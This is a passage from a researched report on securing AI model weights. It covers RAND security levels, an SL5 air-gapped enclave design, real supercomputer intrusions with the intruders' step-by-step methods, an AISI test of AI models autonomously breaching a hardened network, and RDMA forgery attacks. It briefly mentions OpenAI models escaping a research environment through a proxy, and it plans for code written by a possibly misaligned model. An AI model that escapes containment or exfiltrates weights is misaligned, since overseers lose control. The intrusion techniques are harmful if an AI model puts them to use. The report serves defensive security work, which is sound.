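This argument is persuasive for short links inside a rack but weaker for switches. Guards cannot detect malicious firmware that arrived with a switch, but end-to-end encryption would stop that switch from reading or altering the data. The switch would still need a way to send stolen weights out of the enclave, so the main benefit of encryption in this case may be protection against sabotage. Encryption is more valuable in a rented cluster, where the customer does not choose the guards or the switches and the network may connect to the internet.

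Neither guards nor encrypted links protect against a compromised accelerator assigned to the job, because it receives the keys along with the data. An operator can tighten access to a building much faster than a manufacturer can redesign a chip. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they urge AI companies to press chip makers for these features while the designs can still change.

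## An air-gapped network with enclaves for model weights

Besides encrypted chip links, Thiergart and colleagues propose in the SL5 draft that AI companies train and use their most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. This is the draft's main proposal, and the enclaves for model weights would sit inside that network.

The argument for an air gap comes from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. It concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods were not yet enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Such states hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Even a correctly configured firewall or login page can contain one. Disconnecting the system prevents a remote attacker from reaching these flaws over the internet.

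### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Isolation of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial firewall; encryption across untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers; access only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it |
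| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central locations on dedicated machines; staff work through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Physically separate systems; hardware limits on all data leaving them |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that run the model but cannot output its weights |

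An isolated network first appears at SL3, as one of several options. Researchers who need to work freely with the weights can use a room whose computers have no outside connections, provided no storage device enters or leaves. They can also run any code on a server that returns only a small amount of data, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. SL4 extends such a limit to every connection, for example 5% a year. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any means, including discs that people carry out.

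These numbers depend heavily on the size of the model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will compress each weight to four bits. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections would then be 35 GB, less than one month's allowance. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, but at 50 GB a month, a thief could still take 60% of a one-terabyte model in a year. The SL4 and SL5 figures allow the same amount only for a model of 12 terabytes. For smaller models the SL4 limit is stricter, and it still applies to network connections at SL5.

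RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two security levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because most such operations never become public.

### An outer network and inner enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. They want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Their main example is a company that has almost automated its own AI research. It gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it has less reason to keep that model online.

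The outer network holds the researchers' workstations, their code and most experiments. It can span several sites, including city offices, if traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. "Air-gapped" here means the network has no outside connections, although its own cables may run for hundreds of miles.

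The enclaves are for training, fine-tuning, and running the protected model, and for research on its inner workings. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and its machines run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write or run code interactively in an enclave.

| Crossing | What may pass | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to outer network | Datasets, code, software | Staging area with automated screening and human review |
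| One outer-network site to another | Ordinary research traffic | Two encryption devices in series |
| Outer network to enclave | Signed code, data, requests to the model | Testing and signing of code; fixed interfaces |
| Enclave to outer network | Answers and results | Hardware cap on the data rate |
| Enclave to enclave | Weights and other large transfers | Encrypted storage devices that staff transport |

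The staging area is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools there look for malicious code and poisoned training data, and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag. This arrangement removes live proxies like the one OpenAI's models escaped through. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current screening cannot reliably catch sophisticated poisoning. An air gap therefore protects better against remote intruders than against harmful material the company itself brings in. RAND gives the example of the Stuxnet worm, which reached Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers.

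The draft gives no procedure for taking material out of the outer network. Under RAND's rules, several people would have to approve each transfer, and staff would use media with too little capacity to hold the weights, such as optical discs.

### A hardware cap on outbound traffic

Data leaving an enclave passes through hardware that limits the transfer rate. Most other controls depend on recognising an attack, such as a reviewer spotting malicious code or a monitoring tool detecting unusual traffic. The rate limit still works if both fail. An intruder who controls every server in the enclave cannot exceed it, and disguising the data does not help.

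To set the cap, the company divides the size of a useful stolen copy by the time that theft should take. RAND suggests assuming that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the weights in memory, because a thief can compress them and may need only part of the model. Suppose the company wants theft to take five years:

- A 140 GB model has a useful copy of 14 GB. The cap is about 710 bits per second, enough for 22 tokens of plain text at four bytes per token.
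- A 4-terabyte model has a useful copy of 400 GB. The cap is about 20,000 bits per second, or roughly 630 tokens.

If each running copy of the larger model writes 50 tokens per second, the link can carry the output of about 12 copies. A company with thousands of copies doing research would need far more bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave, discarding the model's intermediate reasoning, or sending out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out.

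RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculation above suggests that the disruption depends on how the company uses the model. A cap interferes little with a large model that returns a few test scores, but much more with one that writes code all day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, and they have not yet proposed a specific limit.

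Such a cap cannot protect algorithms because they are too small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing knowledge of algorithms among staff so that few people know all of it. Against the most capable states, it also recommends isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work and travel. In the SL5 design, the air gap around the outer network provides part of this protection.

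### Why AI-run experiments stay outside the enclaves

A model that does research runs code that often nobody has read, which conflicts with the rule that only tested and signed code may run near the weights. The draft's solution is to separate the model from its experiments:

1. The model runs inside the enclave and writes the code for an experiment.
2. The code leaves as text through the capped link.
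3. A confined physical or virtual machine on the outer network runs it with few privileges.
4. The results go back to the model as input.

The code runs on a machine that holds no protected weights. If it is malicious, whether because the model is misaligned or because an attacker has manipulated it, it would have to break out of that machine and then into the enclave to reach the weights. This arrangement does not suit experiments on the protected model itself, such as a new way to fine-tune it, because they need the weights. Code for those experiments has to go through testing and signing.

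### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to try a new fine-tuning method on the company's best model, which is in an enclave in another state.

Researchers leave all wireless devices outside and work at wired terminals. They cannot work from home, because every machine with a network path to protected information must be inside a specially built secure area. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels, which the draft associates with custodians of the weights, may enter such an area without an escort. A company would therefore have to clear most of its researchers to that level or escort them all day.

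Writing code changes the least. The outer network allows quick prototypes that nobody has fully reviewed. But any software library that the company has not yet imported has to pass through the staging area, so a download that now takes a minute could take hours or days.

By late morning the code is ready to test on a smaller, less sensitive model, which can run outside the enclaves. The researcher finds two bugs, fixes them and reruns the test, much as they would at any AI company today.

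In the afternoon the researcher submits the code for use in the enclave. The company tests and reviews it, then signs it. The draft doesn't specify how long this should take. At SL4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that colleagues can stop a malicious change. If the same delay applied to training code, the run would start the next afternoon at the earliest.

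The signed program then enters the enclave, where the accelerators check the signature before running it. Operations on the weights may also need approval from two people. The researcher cannot open a command line, attach a debugger or edit the code. If the program crashes, the corrected version has to go through testing and signing again.

Small results are easy to read, such as test scores and a record of the model's error during training, which take up a few kilobytes. A 10 GB file of the model's internal activity would take 46 days to cross the 20,000-bit-per-second link, so the researcher has to analyse it inside the enclave with another signed program and export only a summary. If the summary raises a new question, the researcher may need another program.

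### Slower research, special buildings and distant sites

Researchers learn by making small changes and seeing what happens, and these rules can turn a ten-minute correction into a one-day wait. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give full access to the weights, so they would violate even its SL3 rules for restricted interfaces.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that only work that needs the weights has to happen in an enclave, and that the outer network is there to keep everything else fast. They also depart from government practice where they expect it to be too burdensome. Thiergart said in the FAR.AI talk *Security* that engineers would not move to the desert to be near a data centre, and the draft accordingly allows city offices. Thiergart also said that the extreme division of information in secret government programmes would make AI research prohibitively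 slow.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much research would be lost by using such a network. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay shows that a leading company will give up time for safety and security, but it also covers work on the model's values. Better evidence may come from the SL5 team, which is now prototyping mock data centres, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

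Buildings are a harder problem because companies cannot easily alter them later. The draft requires secure areas with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and normally no windows. Racks that process protected models need further shielding that reduces escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because their owners could not make them secure enough. Thiergart and colleagues say they published an early draft because of the same lead times. They do not estimate what the buildings would cost, and they leave open whether racks need the full shielding and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

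The rule of one facility per enclave may make some training impossible. Two enclaves cannot connect directly, and anything too large for the capped link has to travel on a storage device. A courier might make one trip a day, but a job that combines gradients every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day. It is unclear whether several buildings on one campus count as a single facility. If they do not, a job on a network like Meta's could not run in one enclave.

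The authors ask for evidence on whether several encryption devices in series could protect a long-distance link between enclaves from the most capable states, and say that good evidence could change this rule. Their caution seems inconsistent with already allowing sites on the outer network to connect this way, but they probably accept more risk for research traffic than for weights.

Employees are another weakness, because an air gap offers little protection against a trusted person who memorises an algorithm or helps sign malicious code. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

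A disconnected system is much easier to build if its software rarely changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, with strict partitions and data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction). RAND says these facilities can be built today with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for most other uses. A training cluster needs new code every day, so the report is only weak evidence that SL5 is achievable for training.

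### Estimates of where laboratories stand

AI companies do not usually publish their RAND security level. In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart said that, in her own assessment, most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun some SL4 work, and others were much further behind.

More recent reports are similar. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

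Together these estimates suggest slow progress over 18 months, but they come from different people and may not use the same test. RAND published its detailed list of SL3 controls, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, only in August 2026. It contains 262 controls, which RAND expects a company could introduce in six to 12 months.

Anthropic's account is consistent with the reports. In August 2026, it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

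Both companies have nevertheless adopted parts of the stricter design. OpenAI keeps much of its technology on systems disconnected from the internet and other networks, and blocks internet connections unless they are specifically approved, according to Babel's *FT*, a summary of a 2025 Financial Times report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more research into similar environments, Mathur reports. These clusters serve a similar purpose to weight enclaves, but a highly restricted cluster can still have outside connections.

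## How intruders have moved through supercomputers

Each of the five designs assumes something about what an intruder does after getting in. The best public evidence of this behavior comes from break-ins at research supercomputers, although these machines usually serve many more outside users than an AI cluster does.

The evidence has large gaps because victims publish little. When several European centres went offline in May 2020, none released details of the intrusions, according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. No public account traces an intruder's movement through a frontier AI company's training cluster. The closest case is OpenAI's incident of July 2026, but it involved models breaking out of a research environment rather than an intruder breaking in. Attackers have also taken over clusters whose owners left Ray, a program that distributes AI work across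 machines, exposed to the internet. Intruders who avoid notice are probably under-represented, since some of these cases came to light only because the intruder made a mistake or wanted attention.

### Stakkato and the San Diego intrusion

Between 2003 and 2005, a series of intrusions called Stakkato reached supercomputers, universities, companies and military systems. Nixon (2013), in *Our Current Threat Environment*, counts more than 1,000 sites over 18 months and describes how the intruder worked through each one:

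1. Log in with a stolen account and switch off the record of typed commands.
2. Find out who the administrators are, where the file servers are, and which other machines the account's owner has used.
3. Try the stolen account on every machine at the site and note which ones run old software.
4. Use a standard exploit to get root on the weakest machine.
5. If the shared file system allows it, hide a program there that gives root to whoever runs it. The intruder can then get root on every machine that mounts the file system.
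6. Otherwise, replace the SSH program with a copy that records passwords, and wait for an administrator to use it.
7. Log in to the next site with the recorded passwords.

The most detailed account from a victim is Singer's *tempting fate* (2005), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Singer does not name the intruder, but the dates and methods match Stakkato's. eWeek's *Crackers Redux* lists San Diego among the victims of one wave of attacks, along with Stanford University, a centre in Las Vegas and TeraGrid, a network of American supercomputing centres.

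In March 2004, someone logged in to a San Diego workstation with a real user's password, which a doctored SSH program at a partner institution had recorded. Within a minute, someone logged in to the same account again from a home internet connection in the Pacific Northwest. Someone then logged in to every other machine where that user had an account.

The intruder then got root on a workstation, probably through a flaw in the kernel. San Diego's staff had installed the patch but had not rebooted the machine, so the patch had not taken effect. They had made the same mistake on several other machines, which the intruder returned to exploit over the following days.

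The intruder next targeted the management host, from which administrators could run commands as root on the centre's other machines. With root on the workstation, the intruder could act as any user there without a password, and chose one who had an account on the management host. The management host trusted the workstation, so it accepted the connection. But running commands as root on that host required a separate credential. The intruder's attempt to do so failed and triggered an automatic email to the staff, which is how they discovered the intrusion.

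San Diego's file server was less well protected. It accepted requests from ordinary programs and didn't verify the user numbers they sent, so the intruder could read and change other users' files without root on any machine. The intruder planted login keys in users' folders, copied Singer's email and later erased some home directories. The staff took several weeks to work out how the intruder had done it. Letting only registered machines mount the file system would not have helped, because the requests could come from a registered machine.

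One setting on the server did limit the damage by denying root privileges to anyone who claimed to be root on another machine. This blocked the fifth step in Nixon's list. Singer knew of another site without this setting, where the intruder planted such a program from one machine and ran it on another.

A newspaper quoted a San Diego spokesperson saying that the intruder had reached only a few perimeter systems. The intruder then got root on a supercomputer's login node, sent its users a taunting message and shut it down. Singer believes the intruder got in through an unpatched file-transfer service that should not have been running there.

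In all, the intruder got root on eight of several hundred machines. The staff could reinstall each one in under two hours because they had automated the process. They changed the passwords of several thousand users and, after the deletions, disconnected the whole centre from the internet until they had fixed the file server.

Singer's account is first-hand and draws on logs the centre kept on a separate server, where the intruder could not easily alter them. The kernel exploit is a well-supported inference. The larger Stakkato case is less certain. A court convicted a 16-year-old of six intrusions, while investigators thought one person or a small group was responsible for the whole series. The taunts suggest the purpose was mainly to show off.

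The same method still worked in 2011, when an intruder broke into Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo. The intrusion, which Nixon investigated, began with the account of a user at a European astrophysics facility. The intruder apparently got root on one login node at 22:08 on 23 June and had installed a password-recording SSH program by 22:18. The intruder did the same on a second login node within three hours, and on a machine called "master" after another three weeks. Nixon estimated that stolen or weak SSH credentials caused 90% of incidents in the research computing community, and that intruders who went on to get root almost always used flaws that already had a patch.

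### SSH keys and the intrusions of May 2020

Many researchers log in with an SSH key instead of a password. The private half of the key is a file on the researcher's own machine, and the public half is on each server they use. Users can protect the private half with a passphrase, but they don't have to, and server administrators cannot check whether a user has set one.

An intruder who breaks into a machine where people keep private keys can often learn where to use them. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, points to two other files that are often stored beside the key. One lists the servers the user has visited. The other can contain the right username and key for each server, and even instructions for passing through a bastion to reach systems behind a firewall. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so these files can lead the intruder to other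 institutions.

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, offline after what it called a "security exploitation" on its login nodes, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Centres in Barcelona, Jülich, Munich, Dresden and Switzerland reported similar incidents that week, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. The incident response team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which coordinates research computing across Europe, warned that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials".

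Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose Balena cluster had 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. Some of them also had accounts elsewhere. The log of the first days shows how slowly an organisation can react even after a warning:

| Time | Event at Bath |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 May, 23:23 | A manager forwards a warning about ARCHER under a vague subject line |
| Tuesday, 13:36 | Staff form a response team and ask Davenport to lead it |
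| Tuesday, 18:07 | Davenport orders a temporary stop to outgoing access, with no sign yet that anyone has root |
| Tuesday, 23:01 | The team reports that intruders have entered Balena and a general Linux service |
| Wednesday, 14:40 | The system administrator concludes that intruders have compromised Balena |
| Wednesday, 15:27 | Balena is offline |
| Friday 22 May, 15:19 | Balena returns to service |

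Forty hours passed between the forwarded warning and the shutdown. The team later treated 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruders may have had ten days on the system. During the response, Davenport found that the university's mail system was marking the team's emails about the incident as spam. The warning had reached Edinburgh by an equally fragile route, from Jülich through the German and then the British branch of the supercomputer maker Cray.

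The intruders got root at some sites. Another centre found a hidden program called ".fonts" that opened a command line with root privileges, and a second file that was probably a tool for altering logs. Investigators outside government never learned how the intruders first got root, though Davenport suspects a zero-day. The team therefore could not be sure it had closed the hole when Balena returned to service.

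The intruders' purpose is disputed. EGI's team blamed cryptocurrency mining, and its advisory listed compromised machines that mined Monero, relayed mining traffic or hid the origin of other connections, according to Vumetric's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* (2020). Edinburgh said reports of mining in the ARCHER incident were incorrect and that it had found no sign of harm to research, client or personal data, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport and others suspected that the mining was camouflage.

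These statements can all be true. EGI (2020) said that mining software had affected some of the attacked facilities, and that it had no evidence so far of an intrusion at its own federation's data centres. Its team had analysed two incidents that were only "potentially" related, so more than one group may have been at work. The use of stolen SSH credentials is well established. Mining is established at some sites, but the intruders' aim at ARCHER and Balena is unknown. The team at Bath found preparatory work by the intruders but no evidence either way on whether they took anything.

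A rule against putting sensitive data on the cluster limited Bath's losses, but an AI company could not adopt such a rule. Three days before the university's first online examinations, Davenport chose to make only the people who had used Balena during the attack change their passwords, rather than all 25,000 university users. When someone suggested disabling every SSH key, Davenport noted how much trouble that would cause users.

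### Kobalos

In February 2021 the security company ESET (2021) described Kobalos, malicious software it had found on supercomputers and other systems. Its operators usually hid it inside the SSH server program. The altered program still accepted ordinary logins, but it opened a hidden channel when a connection came from one particular source port (the number that identifies the caller's end of a connection). After authenticating with a private key and a password, the operators could read and write files or open a command line.

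On most infected systems, ESET also found an altered SSH client that recorded the usernames and passwords of anyone who used it to log in elsewhere. ESET thinks this may partly explain how Kobalos spread. Replacing a server's SSH programs normally requires root access, but ESET did not explain in its announcement how the intruders got it.

Kobalos used a port that must be open for users to log in, so a firewall that filters by port would let it through. It could also relay connections between infected machines, so attackers could use an infected login node to reach infected machines deeper in the cluster that had no direct internet connection.

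ESET found it could sometimes detect Kobalos remotely by connecting from the right source port. It scanned the internet, notified the victims it identified and helped them clean their systems. Such a scan can find only machines that accept connections from the internet, so it would miss infected compute nodes behind a login node. The number of machines involved at each site is therefore uncertain.

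The victims also included a large Asian internet provider and a North American security company. In its longer paper, *A wild Kobalos appears*, ESET says the operators almost certainly chose their targets deliberately. Their aim is unknown. DatacenterDynamics reported that Kobalos did not mine cryptocurrency or run other heavy computations. According to the security staff who worked with ESET, including a team at the physics laboratory CERN, Kobalos was in use before the mining incidents of 2020, and nobody could link the two.

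### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted samples of data it claimed to have stolen from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including Chinese defence agencies. The seller claimed to have more than 10 petabytes and wanted hundreds of thousands of dollars for full access.

The known details of the method come from the alleged hacker, whom the researcher Marc Hofer contacted on Telegram, according to Yee's CNN report *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. The hacker claimed to have entered through a compromised VPN, an encrypted connection that lets outside users into an internal network, and then to have used a network of automated programs to copy the data out over about six months. The reported account includes no details of how these programs moved inside the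 centre or whether they needed root access.

CNN could not verify the origin of the data or the hacker's story, and the Chinese government has not acknowledged a breach, according to BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History*. Experts who examined the samples thought they looked genuine. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne said they were what one would expect from a supercomputing centre. Even if the samples are genuine, they do not prove that the seller has 10 petabytes of data or that the hacker took it in the way described.

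The claimed volume is at least technically plausible. Ten petabytes in six months averages about 5 Gb/s, which a large research centre's internet connection could carry. Cary explained that the hacker could avoid alarms by sending small amounts to many servers. With 1,000 receiving servers, each would get about 5 Mb/s, roughly the rate of a video stream.

An alarm that checks each connection separately could miss this, but a limit on the total data sent out would catch it. RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month would have let out 300 GB in six months, about 1/33,000 of the claimed amount.

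### AI models against a hardened network

These intruders were people, and their work took days or months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has now measured how quickly an AI model can attack a network on its own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

The network represents a small company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its defences. The corporate, management and research systems each have their own Active Directory forest, a separate installation of Microsoft's software for controlling accounts and computers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. Each model started connected to the network but without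 login credentials. It had to obtain the stored password hash of the research forest's chief administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

AISI did not plant a route to this goal, so the models studied the network's protocols, devised and tested attacks, and built or repaired the tools they needed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
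| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

AISI intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services directly. AISI describes this as a position of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a correctly configured outer boundary would have held, but it does show that one wrong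 setting can remove such a boundary without its builders noticing, even when security specialists helped design the network.

The models also had other advantages. AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI watched for attacks or responded to them. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

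Zero Energy has Windows office systems, not a Linux training cluster with a scheduler and an RDMA fabric. The result therefore applies most directly to the corporate and management networks around a cluster, where an intruder might look for administrators' credentials. It also suggests that defenders will have less time to respond. Bath took 40 hours to shut down its cluster after a warning, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours for the whole attack. Attackers may soon not need access to OpenAI's models, since Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027.

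### How the five designs would have fared

A firewall at the edge would not necessarily have kept these intruders out. Singer points out that San Diego would have had to allow SSH for its users, and the intruder also came in over SSH, often from the same outside machines as the users. Zones would have been more useful once the intruders were inside. A separate management network would have prevented a San Diego workstation from contacting the management host. Rules on outbound connections would also have hindered mining, since a miner has to send its results somewhere.

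Zero trust addresses the most common method of entry, logging in with valid credentials, which intruders used in the San Diego, Oslo and May 2020 cases. If a second login factor had been required, a recorded password or copied key would not have been enough, and ESET names this measure as a defence against Kobalos. With short-lived certificates like Isambard-AI's, a stolen credential would soon have become useless. An AI company could go further and accept logins only from its own registered laptops, which would be difficult for a university with users at many institutions. These measures are weaker once an intruder has root on a login node, because the intruder can then take over sessions that users have already opened.

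The cases provide almost no evidence about isolation in the fabric. Researchers have hijacked RDMA connections in laboratories, but none of these victims reported an intruder doing so. The intruders had easier routes through SSH and shared files, and a victim might not have noticed an attack that bypassed the operating system. DPUs could still have helped by enforcing a block on outgoing connections that an intruder with root could not remove.

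Encrypting the traffic between accelerators would not have affected any of the known intrusions. SSH already encrypts passwords on the network, but the doctored programs recorded them on the user's machine before they were encrypted.

An air gap would have blocked remote entry in all the real cases, but it would also have shut out the remote users these centres exist to serve. An AI company has fewer such users, but it would still need the other controls inside the air gap to guard against malicious employees and tampered software. The SL5 draft restricts access to its enclaves more tightly than access to its outer network. Nobody may open a command line in an enclave, so a stolen SSH key would be useless there.

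Prompt reboots are part of the remedy, and none of the five designs covers them. San Diego's main mistake was to delay reboots, and after the intrusion it gave them priority over keeping machines running. Operators of long training jobs have a strong incentive to delay reboots too. But in a nine-day outage like Bath's, a 4,096-GPU cluster would lose about 885,000 GPU-hours, as much as it would lose in 12 years of the weekly 20-minute restarts described earlier.

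The table lists the barrier that would most likely have stopped each step. These are judgements from incomplete accounts, and the Tianjin entries assume that the hacker's story is true.

| Case | Step | What the intruder did | Barrier | Design that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2004 | Entry | Used a password recorded at another site | Second login factor | Zones, zero trust |
| | Root | Exploited a flaw on machines that staff had patched but not rebooted | Prompt reboots | None specifically |
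| | Spread | Tried to use the management host from a workstation | Separate management network (a separate credential did stop this step) | Zones |
| | Spread | Changed other users' files through the file server | File server that verifies each user | Zones, zero trust |
| May 2020 | Entry and spread between centres | Used stolen SSH credentials | Second login factor, short-lived certificates | Zero trust |
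| | Root | Used an unknown method | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Mining, at some sites | Connected to outside servers | Block on unapproved outbound connections | Zones |
| Kobalos | Spread | Probably used recorded passwords | Second login factor | Zones, zero trust |
| | Remote control | Reached the hidden channel through the SSH port | Bastion that requires a login before any connection to the server | Zones, zero trust |
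| Tianjin, alleged | Entry | Came in through a compromised VPN | No outside connection | Air gap |
| | Theft | Copied out 10 petabytes through many small transfers | Hardware cap on total outbound data | Air gap with enclaves |
| AISI test, 2026 | Access to internal services | Forged internal addresses | Correctly configured router | Zones |
| | Control of the research systems | Devised new attacks on internal services | Possibly defenders who monitor and respond, which AISI did not test | None specifically |

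## Whether fabric isolation holds against a compromised node

An operator who relies on partitions assumes that someone with full control of a server still cannot reach machines outside its partition. None of the intrusions in the previous section tested that assumption, so the evidence comes from researchers who attacked InfiniBand and RoCE hardware in laboratories. Most of them studied the narrower question of whether an attacker who can already send packets to a machine can interfere with other people's connections to it.

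### Forged packets

A network card accepts an RDMA write if the packet contains the correct connection number, sequence number, memory address and memory key. These checks protect the memory only if an attacker cannot guess the numbers.

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) showed in *ReDMArk* that attackers can often guess the numbers they need to read or change another user's memory, or to break the victim's connection. The attackers they considered were an ordinary user on another machine, someone with root there, someone who controls the network, and malware inside a victim's own program. Xing, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Bedrock* that the network cards assigned connection numbers in order and that the memory keys followed patterns. The packet sequence number has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values. An attacker could try them all in 10 seconds with a card from Mellanox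 (now part of NVIDIA) and in 23 seconds with one from Broadcom.

The forgery worked on RoCE but not on native InfiniBand, where the card builds the packets and many engineers thought forgery was impossible. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) later forged packets on both. They tested two attackers who could not watch the victim's traffic. One was an ordinary user who shared a server and its network card with the victim, and the other had root on a different machine.

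The ordinary user could insert packets into any connection on the shared card, including the operating system's. An RDMA packet identifies the receiving connection but not the sending one, so the receiver cannot tell which program on a machine sent it. The researchers' tool tried every sequence number in 1.6 seconds. At that rate, trying every 32-bit number would take about seven minutes, and trying every 128-bit number, a common length for the tags that encryption adds, would take about 10^24 years.

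The attacker with root on another machine also had to appear to send from the victim's address. InfiniBand's subnet manager assigns addresses, but Taranov and colleagues found that root could change a machine's own address for a few seconds, until the subnet manager corrected it. This worked every time on their cluster, although engineers had generally believed that only the subnet manager could assign addresses. *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* (Schmitt, Graham and colleagues, 2019) had reported a failed attempt to change the same kind of address, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe.

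Taranov and colleagues then attacked NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use solid-state drives in another server as if they were local. The storage server refused direct connections from the attacker but accepted packets forged to look like part of the victim's connection. Without administrator rights, the researchers bypassed the file system's permissions and overwrote data on the remote drive. They also made a program read false data without changing the data on the drive. In a training cluster, the same technique could feed a job altered training data, and a later check of the stored files would not reveal the change.

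Linux's own driver mostly resisted the false-data attack because it opens each piece of memory to RDMA only briefly. SPDK, a popular storage toolkit, was more vulnerable because it leaves its memory open to avoid the delay of repeatedly opening and closing it.

Taranov and colleagues did not test an attacker in a different partition from the victim. Where InfiniBand switches check partition keys, using another node's address should not help such an attacker, because the switch looks at which port a packet came from. Within a single partition, however, the switch would let the forged packets through.

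### Slowdowns and disconnections

Some of the attacks only disrupt traffic, but that could be enough for sabotage. RDMA networks send notices that tell a card to slow down when a link is congested, and the card can't verify who sent them. On a RoCE network, Taranov and colleagues used root on one machine to send false notices to another, which cut the victim's speed from 2,713 MB per second to 0.04. Transferring the 140 GB of weights from earlier examples would take 52 seconds at the normal speed and about 40 days at the reduced speed, so one such connection could hold up a whole training job.

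The researchers could also forge disconnect requests without administrator rights and from anywhere on the network, even with IPsec encryption turned on. The attacker does need two secret numbers that belong to the connection. The software sends these unencrypted, and the researchers' tool worked them out within an hour on a machine where the attacker could log in. If a false disconnection stopped a training job, the job would lose all its work since the last checkpoint.

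In another test, one ordinary user took every RDMA connection a server could open, so neither other users nor the operating system could open a new one.

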